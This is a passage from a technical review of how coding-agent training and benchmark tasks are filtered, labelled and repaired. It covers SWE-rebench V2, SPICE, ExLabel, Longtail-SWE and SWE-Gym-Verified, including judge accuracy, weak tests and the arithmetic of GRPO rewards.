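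The paper's appendix contains the full prompt, which confirms that the judges see the reference fix and tests and use the scale from 0 to 3. It doesn't state which scores count as adequate or how to combine the three judges' scores. If only a 0 counted, the filter would remove far more tasks than the comparison with human labels suggests. The prompt also describes the issues as coming from Python projects, although 78% of the final tasks are in other languages.

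The filter's error rates are therefore unknown. If one judge's objection was enough to discard a task, the filter should catch at least as many underspecified statements as gpt-oss-120b does alone, but also discard at least as many sound ones. The team could measure the error rates by running the exact filter on OpenAI's 1,699 labelled tasks.

### Labels for unfair tests

SWE-rebench V2 uses gpt-oss-120b to read each task's issue, tests and reference fix and label any faults. The filter doesn't remove tasks for faults in their tests, so users can decide which tasks to drop. The labels come from a study in which seven models each attempted 300 tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 25.2% of the tasks on average. After examining the failed attempts, the team defined seven kinds of problem. A task with none of them gets the label A.

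| Label | Problem |
|---|---|
| B1 | A correct fix may fail tests of unrelated code |
| B2 | The tests expect names that the statement doesn't give |
| B3 | Essential information is behind a link |
| B4 | The statement leaves out the expected behaviour or other essentials |
| B5 | The reference fix includes unrelated changes that the tests may require |
| B6 | The task needs specialist knowledge that isn't in the statement or repository |
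| B7 | Some tests are inside the files that the reference fix changes |

One task labeled B4 comes from cxx, a library for combining Rust and C++ code. A user asked for ways to create new lists and to add and remove items in a list, and called the adding function `push_back`. The developers added only that function and named it `push`. The judge correctly flagged the request as an imprecise description of the change, but did not apply B2, the label for unstated names.

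A model also writes an interface note for each task, which names and describes the functions that the tests call. The note for the cxx task gives the name `push`. The notes can also reveal faults that the labels miss. In a task from WTForms, a Python library for web forms, the issue is a request for the library to use HTML 5 widgets. According to the note, looking up a missing setting must now return `None` instead of `False`, which nobody would guess from the issue. The judge still gave this task the label A, with a confidence of 0.96.

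Badertdinov and colleagues tested the labels by comparing how often models solved tasks with and without them. Given three attempts, Gemini solved 34% of the tasks labelled A and 4% of the others. This doesn't prove that the others are flawed, because the judge may just be separating hard tasks from easier ones. Label B6, for example, covers tasks that need specialist knowledge, which are hard even if their tests are fair. The team also notes that B1 often isn't a defect, since the tests may have caught real damage to other code. Finally, the labels were derived from these same models' failures, so we would expect lower pass rates on tasks not labelled A.

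Aggarwal and Hu faced the same problem with their flags on SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, and the gap remained above 50 points when they compared tasks of similar difficulty. They didn't treat this as proof, so they loosened the tests and regraded the failed patches. The Nebius team could do the same with the 6,300 attempts from its study.

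A label also applies to a whole task, so it doesn't show which line of a test needs repair. In their audit of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues flag individual checks within the tests instead.

### Faults that the labels don't cover

None of the seven labels covers tests that accept wrong patches. Liu and colleagues trace this gap to OpenAI's form, which had the same gap and supplied the human labels the team used as its standard. The labelling model also doesn't run any code.

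Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of error by running code. They gave an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B the reference fix, the tests and a working copy of the project. The agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the reference fix, then ran the tests on both. The agent accepted 1,776 of the 5,308 SWE-rebench V2 tasks that still worked.

| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
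|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 1,303 | 25% |
| Accepted after rewriting the statement | 473 | 9% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 1,227 | 23% |
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 1,155 | 22% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 642 | 12% |
| Reference fix doesn't fully resolve the issue | 499 | 9% |
| Failed rewrite or error | 9 | 0.2% |

One rejected task comes from Azure's Linux agent, a program that manages virtual machines. A user reported that its help text left out an option. The program's `usage()` function prints the help text, but the test checks for it in the function's return value. The auditing agent added the missing option to the printed text, as the user wanted, but the test failed.

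Other verdicts are less certain. Python 3.11 renamed its `EnumMeta` class to `EnumType`, and an issue in the hardware-design library Amaranth proposed the same change for Amaranth's own `EnumMeta`. The agent made `EnumType` a second name for the old class, and all 20 tests passed. Liu and colleagues count the patch as wrong because it didn't really rename anything. But Python also kept both names, so a maintainer might have been satisfied with the patch.

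The breakdown also depends on the agent's own account of the patches it wrote, which nobody checked independently, and the agent may well have rejected some sound tasks. Even so, weak tests seem to be about as common in SWE-rebench V2 as overly strict ones, and the dataset's labels cover only the strict ones. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) builds on the V2 pipeline and adds a stage that repairs defective tasks.

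### Problem statements written from pull requests

Most pull requests have no linked issue, so the team built a second collection of 126,300 tasks from these, using projects that the agent had already installed. A model wrote each problem statement from the developers' description of the pull request and the reference fix. The team prompted it to explain the problem and the expected behaviour without giving file names, function names, code or algorithms.

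Badertdinov and colleagues checked 509 of these statements for details that give away the solution. They found some leakage in 23% of them and explicit leakage in 2.4%. At those rates, about 29,000 statements in the whole collection have some leakage, and about 3,000 of those have explicit leakage. A model trained on them can pass by following hints instead of working out the fix.

Removing every hint would leave out names that the tests require. The interface notes supply these names separately, so a user can add them without revealing how the function works.

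These tasks carry the same kind of labels, and their format shows that they received little checking. The field list in Nebius' *SWE rebench V2 PRs* includes a misspelled "detecte d_issues" and a field called "test_build_phylogeny" among the quality labels. The labelling model apparently invented both, and nobody removed them.

### Whether the filtering improves training

Badertdinov and colleagues did not train agents on differently filtered versions of the data. They say such experiments are needed to show how the labels and interface notes affect learning, but are outside the paper's scope. So there is no direct evidence that dropping labelled tasks or applying the clarity filter produces a better model.

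Liu and colleagues did compare training sets, but they tested their own audit instead of these labels. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 tasks that their agent had accepted from SWE-rebench V2 and two other open collections. They trained a second copy of the model on 7,500 tasks that ran correctly, most of which the agent had rejected. The first model did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two. By step 250, it also solved 35% of its training tasks on every attempt, compared with 24% for the second model.

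About nine in ten tasks in the second set had failed the audit, so Liu and colleagues' label for it, "unfiltered", is misleading. A truly unfiltered sample would contain about 42% accepted tasks. The comparison therefore shows that accepted tasks are better for training than rejected ones, but it probably overstates the benefit of filtering an ordinary collection.

Their other experiment is a cleaner comparison. They used a model to strengthen the tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests had accepted a wrong patch. They then trained two copies of the small model on these tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The copy trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most of the study's comparisons rest on a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.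 But the gain came from repairing weak tests, which none of the labels in SWE-rebench V2 would have identified.

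## SPICE and ExLabel: judges guided by past human annotations

The judges that screened SWE-rebench V2 work from a fixed rubric with one example issue for each score. OpenAI's annotators explained every rating in writing, and their explanations show how people applied the rubric to thousands of real cases. Two tools use these explanations to guide a language model. SPICE (2025) condenses a few of them into a checklist. ExLabel (October 2026) builds a searchable collection of lessons from about 2,000 labelled tasks.

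### What a label costs

Oliva and colleagues, who built SPICE, estimate that labelling a task the way OpenAI did costs about $100, assuming three annotators and a moderator each spend 20 minutes on it at $75 an hour. They also labelled 840 SWE-Gym tasks themselves, with two researchers reading each one. This took 882 hours, or 1.05 hours per task, including time to get to know each project, and everyone who took part reported burnout.

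Labelling the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would cost $3.2 million at $100 per task, and would take one person almost 19 years of full-time work at 1.05 hours per task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the paper that introduces ExLabel, gives the $100 and 1.05-hour figures together as if they described the same work, but 1.05 hours at $75 an hour is only $79.

Oliva and colleagues estimate that SPICE costs $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, which is probably too low. In their cost table, they assume that the model reads 9,486 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, but they also report a median of 75,000 tokens for judging the tests alone.

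The ExLabel researchers, most of them at Zhejiang University, later ran both tools on 5,000 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model. SPICE cost $38.42 and ExLabel $35.21, or less than a cent per task. At that rate, either tool could label all of SWE-rebench V2 for about $250. ExLabel cost under two cents per judgement even with the most expensive of the three models they tried.

### How SPICE uses the annotators' reasons

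SPICE judges the problem statement and the tests separately. To write the prompt for judging statements, Oliva and colleagues chose 20 issues that all three of OpenAI's annotators had scored the same, five for each score from 0 to 3. They used a model to find recurring reasons in the annotators' explanations, such as missing context, vague wording or no way to reproduce the bug, and turned these reasons into the prompt's checklist. The prompt contains no example issues because examples often confused the judge.

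Judging tests requires more knowledge of the project, so SPICE runs Aider, an open-source programming assistant that gives the model a condensed map of the repository along with the files that the reference fix and the tests change. The model scores the tests and explains the score. If it finds any fault, it must also describe a valid patch that the tests would reject. SPICE makes each judgement three times and keeps the majority verdict.

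On 110 tasks, SPICE agreed with the majority of OpenAI's annotators 87.3% of the time about whether the issue statement was clear and 68.5% of the time about the tests. Oliva and colleagues don't report how many of these tasks the annotators had flagged, so it is unclear how much better this is than always giving the same answer. On the labelled examples used for the first SWE-rebench, calling every statement clear would have been right 80% of the time. SPICE's 68.5% for tests is about the same as the 67% that Badertdinov and colleagues got on those examples with a model trained on OpenAI's labels.

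Members of the SPICE team also read its labels and explanations for 48 tasks, and accepted 93.5% of the labels for statements but only 60% of those for tests. Reading the model's explanation first should make people more likely to agree with it, so 60% is a poor result. SPICE tended to be too strict, faulting tests that were simple but adequate. When the reviewers rejected a label, SPICE's three explanations usually had little in common, so a curator could use such disagreement to decide which tasks a person should check.

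*PAIChecker* (2026) describes another automatic checker, which flags pull requests that don't match the issue they are linked to. On 644 SWE-Gym tasks, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, with 78 in common. If each had flagged that many at random, they would have shared about 62. Some of the difference is deliberate. For example, PAIChecker flags a task from the computing library Dask because the reference fix introduces a new bug, a fault that OpenAI's rubric doesn't cover. Still, a curator who used only one of the tools would keep many tasks that the other flags.

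### How ExLabel collects lessons

The ExLabel researchers thought that a fixed checklist was too general for unusual cases, and that human annotators get better by remembering earlier ones. ExLabel starts with an empty collection, which they call an experience bank, and works through tasks that people have already labelled. It repeats five steps for each task:

1. A language model summarises what kind of task it is, what the problem is and what the tests check.
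2. ExLabel uses the summary to search the bank for lessons from similar tasks, comparing both keywords and meaning. It takes the ten closest matches, and the model picks the three most useful.
3. The model reads the task and the three lessons, then predicts a label and gives its reasons.
4. The model compares its prediction with the human label and explanation. It then writes a lesson about how to understand such cases, what reasoning works and, if the prediction was wrong, what it overlooked.
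5. The model adds the lesson to the bank and can revise or delete older lessons that conflict with it.

For a new task without a human label, ExLabel runs only the first three steps. It keeps separate banks for statements and tests. The model doesn't change, so everything ExLabel has learned is text in the banks, which a curator could read and correct.

One lesson comes from a task in xarray, a library for working with tables of data. The tests required the exact wording of an error message, and the model wrongly labeled them fair. The lesson is that a test should accept other wordings of an error message when the exact wording isn't essential.

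The Django task django-15869, about deprecating the `length_is` filter, shows how such a lesson helps. OpenAI's annotators had rejected its test because it required the exact wording of a warning, which the issue doesn't give.

The researchers gave this task to ExLabel and five other methods, and only ExLabel's judgement matched the annotators'. A model with a plain prompt identified that the test matched the warning in the reference fix but counted this in the test's favour, although it is what makes the test unfair. Another method showed the model similar labelled tasks instead of lessons, but the task it retrieved was about handling web addresses and didn't help. SPICE found the relevant files but still rated the tests as accepting every reasonable solution.

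The coding agents Codex and Claude Code searched the repository and found that Django's other deprecation tests also check exact messages, so they concluded that the message was intended behaviour. ExLabel flagged the test after retrieving a lesson against rejecting reasonable alternatives, which begins "Avoid over-specification".

The coding agents' argument has some merit. Zhang and colleagues allow a test to require details that a programmer could infer from the repository. Django's existing code shows that a deprecated feature should raise a warning, and roughly how to phrase it. But a programmer would have to guess the warning's exact wording.

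### How well ExLabel matches the annotators

To compare the methods, the researchers built a test set called SWE-TQ from OpenAI's labels for Python tasks and the Multi-SWE-bench team's labels for seven other languages. They kept only tasks on which all annotators agreed, then removed those they considered mislabelled. This left 300 Python tasks for judging statements, of which 18 (6%) are underspecified. For judging tests, it left 165 Python tasks, of which 56 (34%) have unfair tests. ExLabel built its bank from the tasks outside the test set.

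The main measure is F1, which combines the precision and recall of a method's flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows F1 in percent, averaged over three inexpensive models. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The figure in brackets is the share of sound tasks that the method would discard.

| Method | Python statements | Python tests | Statements, other languages | Tests, other languages |
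|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40 (7%) | 12 (1%) | 20 (17%) | 26 (5%) |
| SPICE | 41 (19%) | 62 (19%) | 14 (33%) | 31 (35%) |
| Codex | 34 (2%) | 24 (5%) | 16 (12%) | 24 (7%) |
| Claude Code | 35 (4%) | 13 (3%) | 18 (11%) | 20 (6%) |
| ExLabel | 59 (2%) | 76 (14%) | 30 (5%) | 37 (16%) |

ExLabel has the highest F1 in every column. Codex and Claude Code ran on the same three inexpensive models as the other methods, so their results don't show how well they would do with their makers' best models.

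Some of the differences amount to only a few tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ExLabel found 11 of the 18 underspecified Python statements and wrongly flagged 7 of the 282 clear ones. The plain prompt found 10 and wrongly flagged 16. SPICE found all 18 but also flagged 81 clear statements. On Python tests, ExLabel found 52 of the 56 unfair ones and wrongly flagged 23 of the 109 fair ones, only slightly better than SPICE, which found 50 and wrongly flagged 26. Most of ExLabel's average lead over SPICE on tests comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With that model, SPICE's F1 fell to 37.5, while ExLabel's was 73.0.

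ExLabel's results are weak in languages other than Python. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it found 9 of 26 underspecified statements and wrongly flagged 32 clear ones. It found 37 of 62 unfair tests and wrongly flagged 86 fair ones, so seven in ten of its test flags were mistakes. Flawed tasks are rarer in this part of SWE-TQ, which lowers precision for any judge, but that can't explain why ExLabel also missed so many more of the unfair tests than it did in Python. This matters for training data because most SWE-rebench V2 tasks aren't in Python.

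The strong results on Python tests may be partly due to how the researchers cleaned the data. They removed the 148 tasks whose faults the annotators had overlooked, mostly unstated error messages. This is reasonable under OpenAI's criteria, but it lets a judge flag every unstated error message and almost never disagree with the remaining labels. ExLabel can learn to do this because its bank comes from data cleaned in the same way. The other methods have to work it out from the task or from general guidance.

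ExLabel also seems to learn most of what it needs about tests from a small share of the labelled tasks. Its F1 on Python tests rose from 12.7 with no bank of lessons to 80.0 with lessons from about 400 tasks, a fifth of the total. That was slightly higher than with all of them. A few general rules may therefore account for most of the gain, and a curator might be able to put them in a plain prompt, though the researchers don't report trying this. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges did well without a bank of lessons, but those judges were much stronger models and the known cases were different.

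For statements, scores did not rise steadily as more labelled tasks were added. F1 on Python statements was 66.7 with a fifth of the data, 56.3 with three-fifths and 61.1 with all of it. In other languages, ExLabel did slightly worse with three-fifths of the data than with no bank. The two sets contain only 18 and 26 underspecified statements, so one or two verdicts can move these scores by several points.

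SPICE and ExLabel both learned from OpenAI's labels, which include almost no examples of tests that accept wrong patches. However, both call their judgement of tests an assessment of "test coverage", which suggests that it would catch tests that check too little.

### Why its scores can't be compared with SWE-rebench V2's

The judge chosen for SWE-rebench V2 had an F1 of 0.17 on problem statements, while ExLabel averages 0.59 on Python statements. Most of that gap could come from the labels. Badertdinov and colleagues counted a statement as underspecified if any annotator flagged it, which gave 651 statements (38%). Of these, SWE-TQ includes only the 61 that all three annotators flagged and leaves out the other 590. Those 61 clear-cut cases are much easier for a judge to find than the full 651, most of which were disputed.

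Badertdinov and colleagues found that SPICE's prompt caught 34% of the flagged statements in their comparison. On SWE-TQ, SPICE caught all the flagged statements with two of the three models and 78% with the third. The two studies used different models, but the choice of labels probably explains much of the difference.

The share of flawed tasks also affects F1, in the opposite direction. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ExLabel finds 61% of the underspecified Python statements and wrongly flags 2.5% of the clear ones, which gives an F1 of 61. If 38% of the statements were underspecified instead of 6%, a judge with the same error rates would have an F1 of 74, because a much larger share of its flags would be correct. A fair comparison would require running both judges on the same tasks with the same labels.

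SWE-TQ probably makes ExLabel look more accurate than it would be in practice, because a training collection also contains disputed tasks. SWE-TQ can't be used to test how ExLabel judges a statement that one engineer finds clear and another doesn't.

### Training a model on the filtered tasks

The researchers also tested whether filtering produces a better coding model. They drew 5,000 random tasks from the first SWE-rebench and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt them. Each filter removed every task whose statement or tests it flagged as flawed. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train a copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate the successful attempts on the remaining tasks. Unlike reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own attempts, supervised fine-tuning gives it worked examples.

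| Filter | Tasks removed | Successful attempts left | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Plain prompt | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Similar labelled tasks as examples | 2,248 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| SPICE | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| Codex | 2,471 | 1,361 | 57.4% |
| Claude Code | 2,465 | 1,330 | 55.6% |
| ExLabel | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

Before this training, the model solved 2.0%. The paper reports that ExLabel's filter improves on the best rival by 14.5% and on no filtering by 21.7%. These are relative gains, equivalent to 8.4 and 11.8 percentage points.

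Filtering tasks before attempting them would also have saved money. Generating attempts for all 5,000 tasks cost $1,681, while labelling the tasks with ExLabel and attempting only those it kept would have cost $496.

The experiment's main weakness is that the paper gives one score per filter and mentions no repeated training runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of model, scaffold and settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much scores vary by chance. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

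The rival filters' gains over no filtering, at most 3.4 points, could therefore be noise. So could the 3.4-point loss with the plain prompt's filter, though it still suggests that an inaccurate filter may be worse than none. ExLabel's 8.4-point lead over the best rival is larger than any gap that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, but they only reran finished models. Retraining the same model on the same data can also change its score, and nobody measured by how much here. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained three times on each set of tasks in their reinforcement-learning study.

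The experiment also didn't compare the filters with removing examples at random. SPICE's filter left only 582 examples, yet the model trained on them scored at least as well as the one trained on all 2,309, so a smaller set may suit this training procedure regardless of which examples it contains. The procedure allowed up to three passes through the examples. If every model completed all three, the one trained on unfiltered data took more than twice as many training steps as the one trained on ExLabel's 1,087 examples. Training another copy on 1,087 randomly chosen examples would show how much of the gain comes from choosing good tasks.

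It isn't obvious why removing tasks with unfair tests should help so much in this kind of training, because a task whose tests reject nearly every correct patch yields few successful attempts and so adds little to the training set. Still, the tasks that ExLabel removed supplied 1,222 of the 2,309 successful attempts. In some of these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task statement didn't give, and a model trained to imitate such attempts could learn to guess too. ExLabel may also have favoured smaller tasks. In OpenAI's data, tasks with fair tests have much shorter reference fixes, and so do most tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

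That similarity makes SWE-bench Verified a questionable test of this filter. OpenAI used its annotators' labels to select the benchmark's 500 tasks, and ExLabel learned from many of the same labels. ExLabel may therefore have chosen training tasks that resemble the benchmark, which would improve the model's score more than its performance on other work. The rival method that retrieves similar labelled tasks used the same labels and gained much less, so access to the labels alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers didn't test the trained models on any other benchmark.

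The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified are less likely to have created ExLabel's lead, because grading errors that affect all models equally shrink the gaps between them. The tests could exaggerate the lead only if their errors favoured ExLabel's model, for example because it wrote more incomplete fixes that weak tests accept. Regrading all the models' patches with strengthened tests, such as PROBE's, would show whether that happened.

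## Longtail-SWE: repairing flawed tasks instead of discarding them

ExLabel's filter removed almost two-thirds of the 5,000 tasks in its training experiment. Filtering this heavily also changes what kind of task is left. For *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a benchmark of 300 tasks in nine languages, Kabir Khandpur (2025) rejected vague issues and tests that would fail valid solutions. Khandpur noted in the release notes that selecting tasks this way favours pull requests that change only a few lines. The benchmark's median reference fix changes 10 lines.

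Filtering is also wasteful in languages with few suitable projects. *Longtail-SWE*, by Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev at Nebius, targets 13 less common languages, including Haskell, Scala and Swift. When the team used SWE-rebench V2's installation agent and kept only the tasks its labels marked as sound, they got six working tasks in Kotlin and two in Scala. They therefore built a system that repairs tasks, which produced a benchmark of 202 tasks.

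### The repair loop

The team started with 3,261 pull requests and had the model Kimi K3 apply V2's labels. They kept the tasks labelled A (no fault found) and two kinds that looked repairable: B2, whose tests expect unstated names, and B5, whose tests may depend on incidental details of the reference fix.

An agent then installed each project and made a first round of corrections to the tests. These corrections matter in compiled languages, where a test file won't compile if it calls a function that doesn't exist yet, so none of its tests can run on the old code. In 56 of the final 202 tasks, the agent also hid passages that gave away the implementation. For example, in an issue about logging in LiveKit's Android library, it replaced the user's three suggested solutions with "HIDDEN".

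Each working task then entered a loop:

1. A *solver*, a coding agent that sees only the problem statement and the repository, attempts the task.
2. A *judge* reads the record of the attempt, the patch and the test results, and compares them with the statement, the tests and the reference fix. It decides whether a failure was the solver's mistake or a fault in the task. It also looks for wrong patches that passed.
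3. If the judge finds a fault, a *repairer* edits the tests, adds clarifications to the end of the statement, or does both. It can't change the reference fix.
4. The system puts the revised tests through the usual admission check. If they fail, the repairer receives the error log and the system goes back to the last version that worked.
5. The judge reviews the revised task. Once it accepts, a second judge and then a third, each using a different model, review the task in the same way. Any new objection sends it back for repair.

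The repairer can only add to the statement because rewriting it could turn the issue into a different problem. With an addendum, the original request still applies, and anyone can see what the repairer added.

If only the tests have changed, the system regrades the existing patches, which takes much less compute than a new attempt. The solver never saw the tests, so changing them couldn't have affected what it wrote. If the task statement has changed, the solver has to try again because it has new information.

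### Loosening one test and strengthening another

The load-testing tool amoc is written in Erlang, which can store text as a list of characters or as a block of bytes called a binary. Modules in amoc need a description, and one issue was a request to accept descriptions stored as binaries, the form used by the related language Elixir.

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted this task three times. All three patches accepted binaries and still accepted lists, as the issue required, but they failed because the tests also required lists to be converted into binaries. The reference fix does this conversion, but the issue doesn't mention it. The same patches pass the repaired tests, which still check that a binary description stays unchanged but, for a list, check only that amoc processes it successfully.

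Another repair made the tests stricter. The task was to remove certain declarations, called `NoThunks` instances, from error types throughout the ledger software of the cryptocurrency Cardano. One of Opus's patches missed five declarations but still passed, because the original tests covered only a few of the types. The repaired tests cover many more, and the patch fails on exactly the five declarations it missed.

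To measure the overall effect of the repaired tests, Dobrovolskii and colleagues used them to regrade three Opus patches for each of the 63 tasks whose statements had not changed. The share that passed rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. If the repaired tests are right, the old ones had rejected at least 57% of Opus's correct patches.

Tests that had become too lenient would also raise the pass rate. In a later review, the team revised tests after examining patches from eight of the nine models it evaluated, probably including Opus, so the new tests may suit those patches unusually well. Engineers could check this by reading a sample of the patches that pass only the new tests.

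### How many tasks survived

The table compares the team's method with a narrower one that used V2's installation agent and only tasks labelled A. In the last three rows, the narrower method's figures count the repaired tasks it would also have found.

| Stage | Narrower route | Longtail-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 3,261 | 3,261 |
| Kept after labelling | 1,096 | 2,640 |
| Passed the admission check | 377 | 1,247 |
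| Passed again in the finished environment | 364 | 1,201 |
| Accepted after repair | 197 | 533 |
| Hard enough for the benchmark | 80 | 237 |
| Kept after the final review | 68 | 202 |

The team stopped processing a language once it had at least 30 accepted tasks, so the 56% drop from 1,201 to 533 is not the repair failure rate. The 237 harder tasks took 4.2 rounds of repair on average, and one took 14.

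Most of the other 296 accepted tasks were too easy. The team tested difficulty with Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, and set aside tasks that it solved in all three attempts, unless that left a language with too few tasks. The team released the easier tasks separately.

The final tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Multilingual. Their reference fixes add 415 lines across 13 files on average, compared with 29 lines across fewer than two files. Repair helped to keep large tasks, but the team also prioritized large changes and removed easy tasks, so repair explains only part of the difference in size.

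The last review used 5,688 attempts, three by each of eight models on each of the 237 tasks. People and several language models examined the patches and logs together. They corrected errors in the grading program, made further repairs, and excluded 35 tasks that they couldn't fix without changing what the tasks were about. The tests for some of these didn't check all the requested features.

All three judges had accepted those 35 tasks, so at least 15% of the tasks they approved still had serious faults. The true share is higher if the review also repaired real faults in the tasks it kept, but the paper doesn't give a count.

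### How far to trust three judges

Dobrovolskii and colleagues also had two engineers check 65 tasks from different stages of the pipeline. The engineers agreed on only 40, little better than chance. After comparing notes, they judged 51 of the tasks flawed and 14 sound. In 21 of the 25 disagreements they decided the task was flawed, usually because one had noticed something the other had missed.

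The three judges caught 49 of the 51 flawed tasks but also rejected half of the sound ones. They accepted only nine tasks, two of which were flawed. Nine is too few for a reliable error rate, but the result is consistent with what the final review found. Sending a sound task for repair wastes money, and the repairer may damage it.

One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, separately reviewed the 364 tasks from the narrower route, all of which had the label A, and found faults in 328 (90%). Some of those objections must be mistaken, because the judges often rejected sound tasks. Even so, an A is weak evidence that a task is sound, and this also applies to the repaired tasks, 97% of which now receive an A.

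Requiring three approvals helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent votes. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

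At the same correlation, three judges would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. Two judges who each miss 30% of flawed tasks would both miss the same 17%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. The correlation may be different for judging code, particularly since Longtail-SWE's judges can see how real patches behaved. Using models from different providers may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that their judgments are about as correlated as those of models from the same provider.

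The roles in the loop also overlap. Kimi K3 serves as installer, solver, repairer and one of the judges, and the other two judges also work as solvers. If Kimi K3 misreads an issue the same way in each role, it could approve a wrong patch or change the tests to fit its misreading. The reference fix must still pass the tests, which limits the damage, and people and other models took part in the final review. The benchmark doesn't obviously favour the models that built it. The two highest scorers, Claude Opus 5.5 (81.5%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (78.4%), took no part in the loop, although Opus helped with the final review.

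### When a clearer statement makes the task easier

Repairs to statements are harder to evaluate. They affected 139 of the 202 tasks, and the team did not measure how much the repairs changed the scores.

One of these tasks comes from FlexiChains, a Julia statistics library. A user asked for a way to merge two summaries of the same data, such as one with averages and one with intervals. The original issue has 68 words, and the repaired statement has 401. The addendum specifies which value to keep if both summaries contain the same statistic, what to return for missing entries, and that a warning must mention "different key types". The tests already checked these details, and nobody could have guessed the warning's wording. But the addendum also tells programmers to handle missing entries, which a good one might have thought of without help.

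*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that solving an original issue and solving an expanded specification are different tasks, so benchmarks should report where added requirements came from. Longtail-SWE includes both versions of each statement, so someone could measure the effect of the added text.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives models short, natural requests instead of long statements. Its website shows SWE-bench Pro's Google Books task as an example of over-specification. An agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that suit each submitted solution. This is close to FrontierCode's adaptive grading and has the same weakness.

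An addendum can also leak the solution. Longtail-SWE's repairer must describe behaviour without revealing the reference fix, but the two are hard to separate. One SWE-bench Pro task included an instruction to change the error handling around a particular call in a decryption function. Dan and colleagues replaced it with a description of which errors the program should report. Their engineers also rejected 26 flags for leaks, more than for any other fault, so models seem poor at recognising leaks. Zhang and colleagues, who repaired statements in a training set, had two models check for leaks, then audited each task again and accepted only 184 of 588 attempted repairs.

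### Experts, and what the loop costs

Human experts can rewrite task statements more freely. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 170 refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The original commit messages are often as short as "refactor auth module", so experts used language models to help write each statement from scratch. They also removed tests that were too strict or went beyond the task, and a final group of reviewers checked that the statement, tests and reference fix agreed.

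This also produced large tasks, with reference fixes averaging 262 lines across 12 files, but the team kept only 170 of 29,782 candidates. The experts only removed bad tests, whereas Longtail-SWE's repairer can replace them with better ones. Shi and colleagues don't report how long the experts worked or how often they disagreed, so we can't compare the two methods on cost or accuracy.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues don't give a cost per task, but they report how many tokens each agent used. The installation agent averaged 2.8 million per run and the repairer 3.3 million, so one installation and 4.2 repairs would take about 16.7 million tokens. Both agents use Kimi K3. Kimi's price list charges $0.30 per million input tokens that the system has recently processed, $3 per million for new input and $15 per million for output. Each task would cost about $5 if almost all the tokens were repeated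 input, and about $50 if they were all new input. The judges and solvers add to this, and a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on the finished benchmark took 2.8 million tokens.

Even at $5 per task, repairing all of SWE-rebench V2 would cost about $160,000, compared with about $250 to label it with ExLabel.

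## SWE-Gym-Verified: what auditing a training set does for the trained model

Repairing tasks at $5 or more each is worthwhile only if grading errors do real harm to the models trained on those tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment published in November 2026. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python tasks from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and released the tasks that passed as SWE-Gym-Verified. They then trained copies of the same model on audited and unaudited tasks.

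### How one group of attempts trains a model

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model attempts a task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

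The reward is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Larger advantages have larger effects.

Suppose a model writes eight patches for a task and five are correct. The tests call a new function by a name that the issue doesn't give, and only two of the correct patches use that name. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing patch gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six, including the three other correct ones, gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

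| Patches | Advantage | Advantage with fair tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, with the expected name | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| 3 correct, with another name | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong | −0.58 | −1.29 |

Training discourages the three correct patches that use a different name exactly as much as the three wrong ones. The two patches that happened to use the name the tests expect get more than twice the credit they would get from fair tests, because fewer patches in the group pass. The model still learns something useful, since correct patches get an average credit of +0.35 and wrong ones −0.58, but it also learns to guess the names that tests expect.

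If no patch passes, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The attempts use computing time, but the model learns nothing from their rewards. The same happens when all eight pass. The model learns from the rewards only when some attempts pass and others fail.

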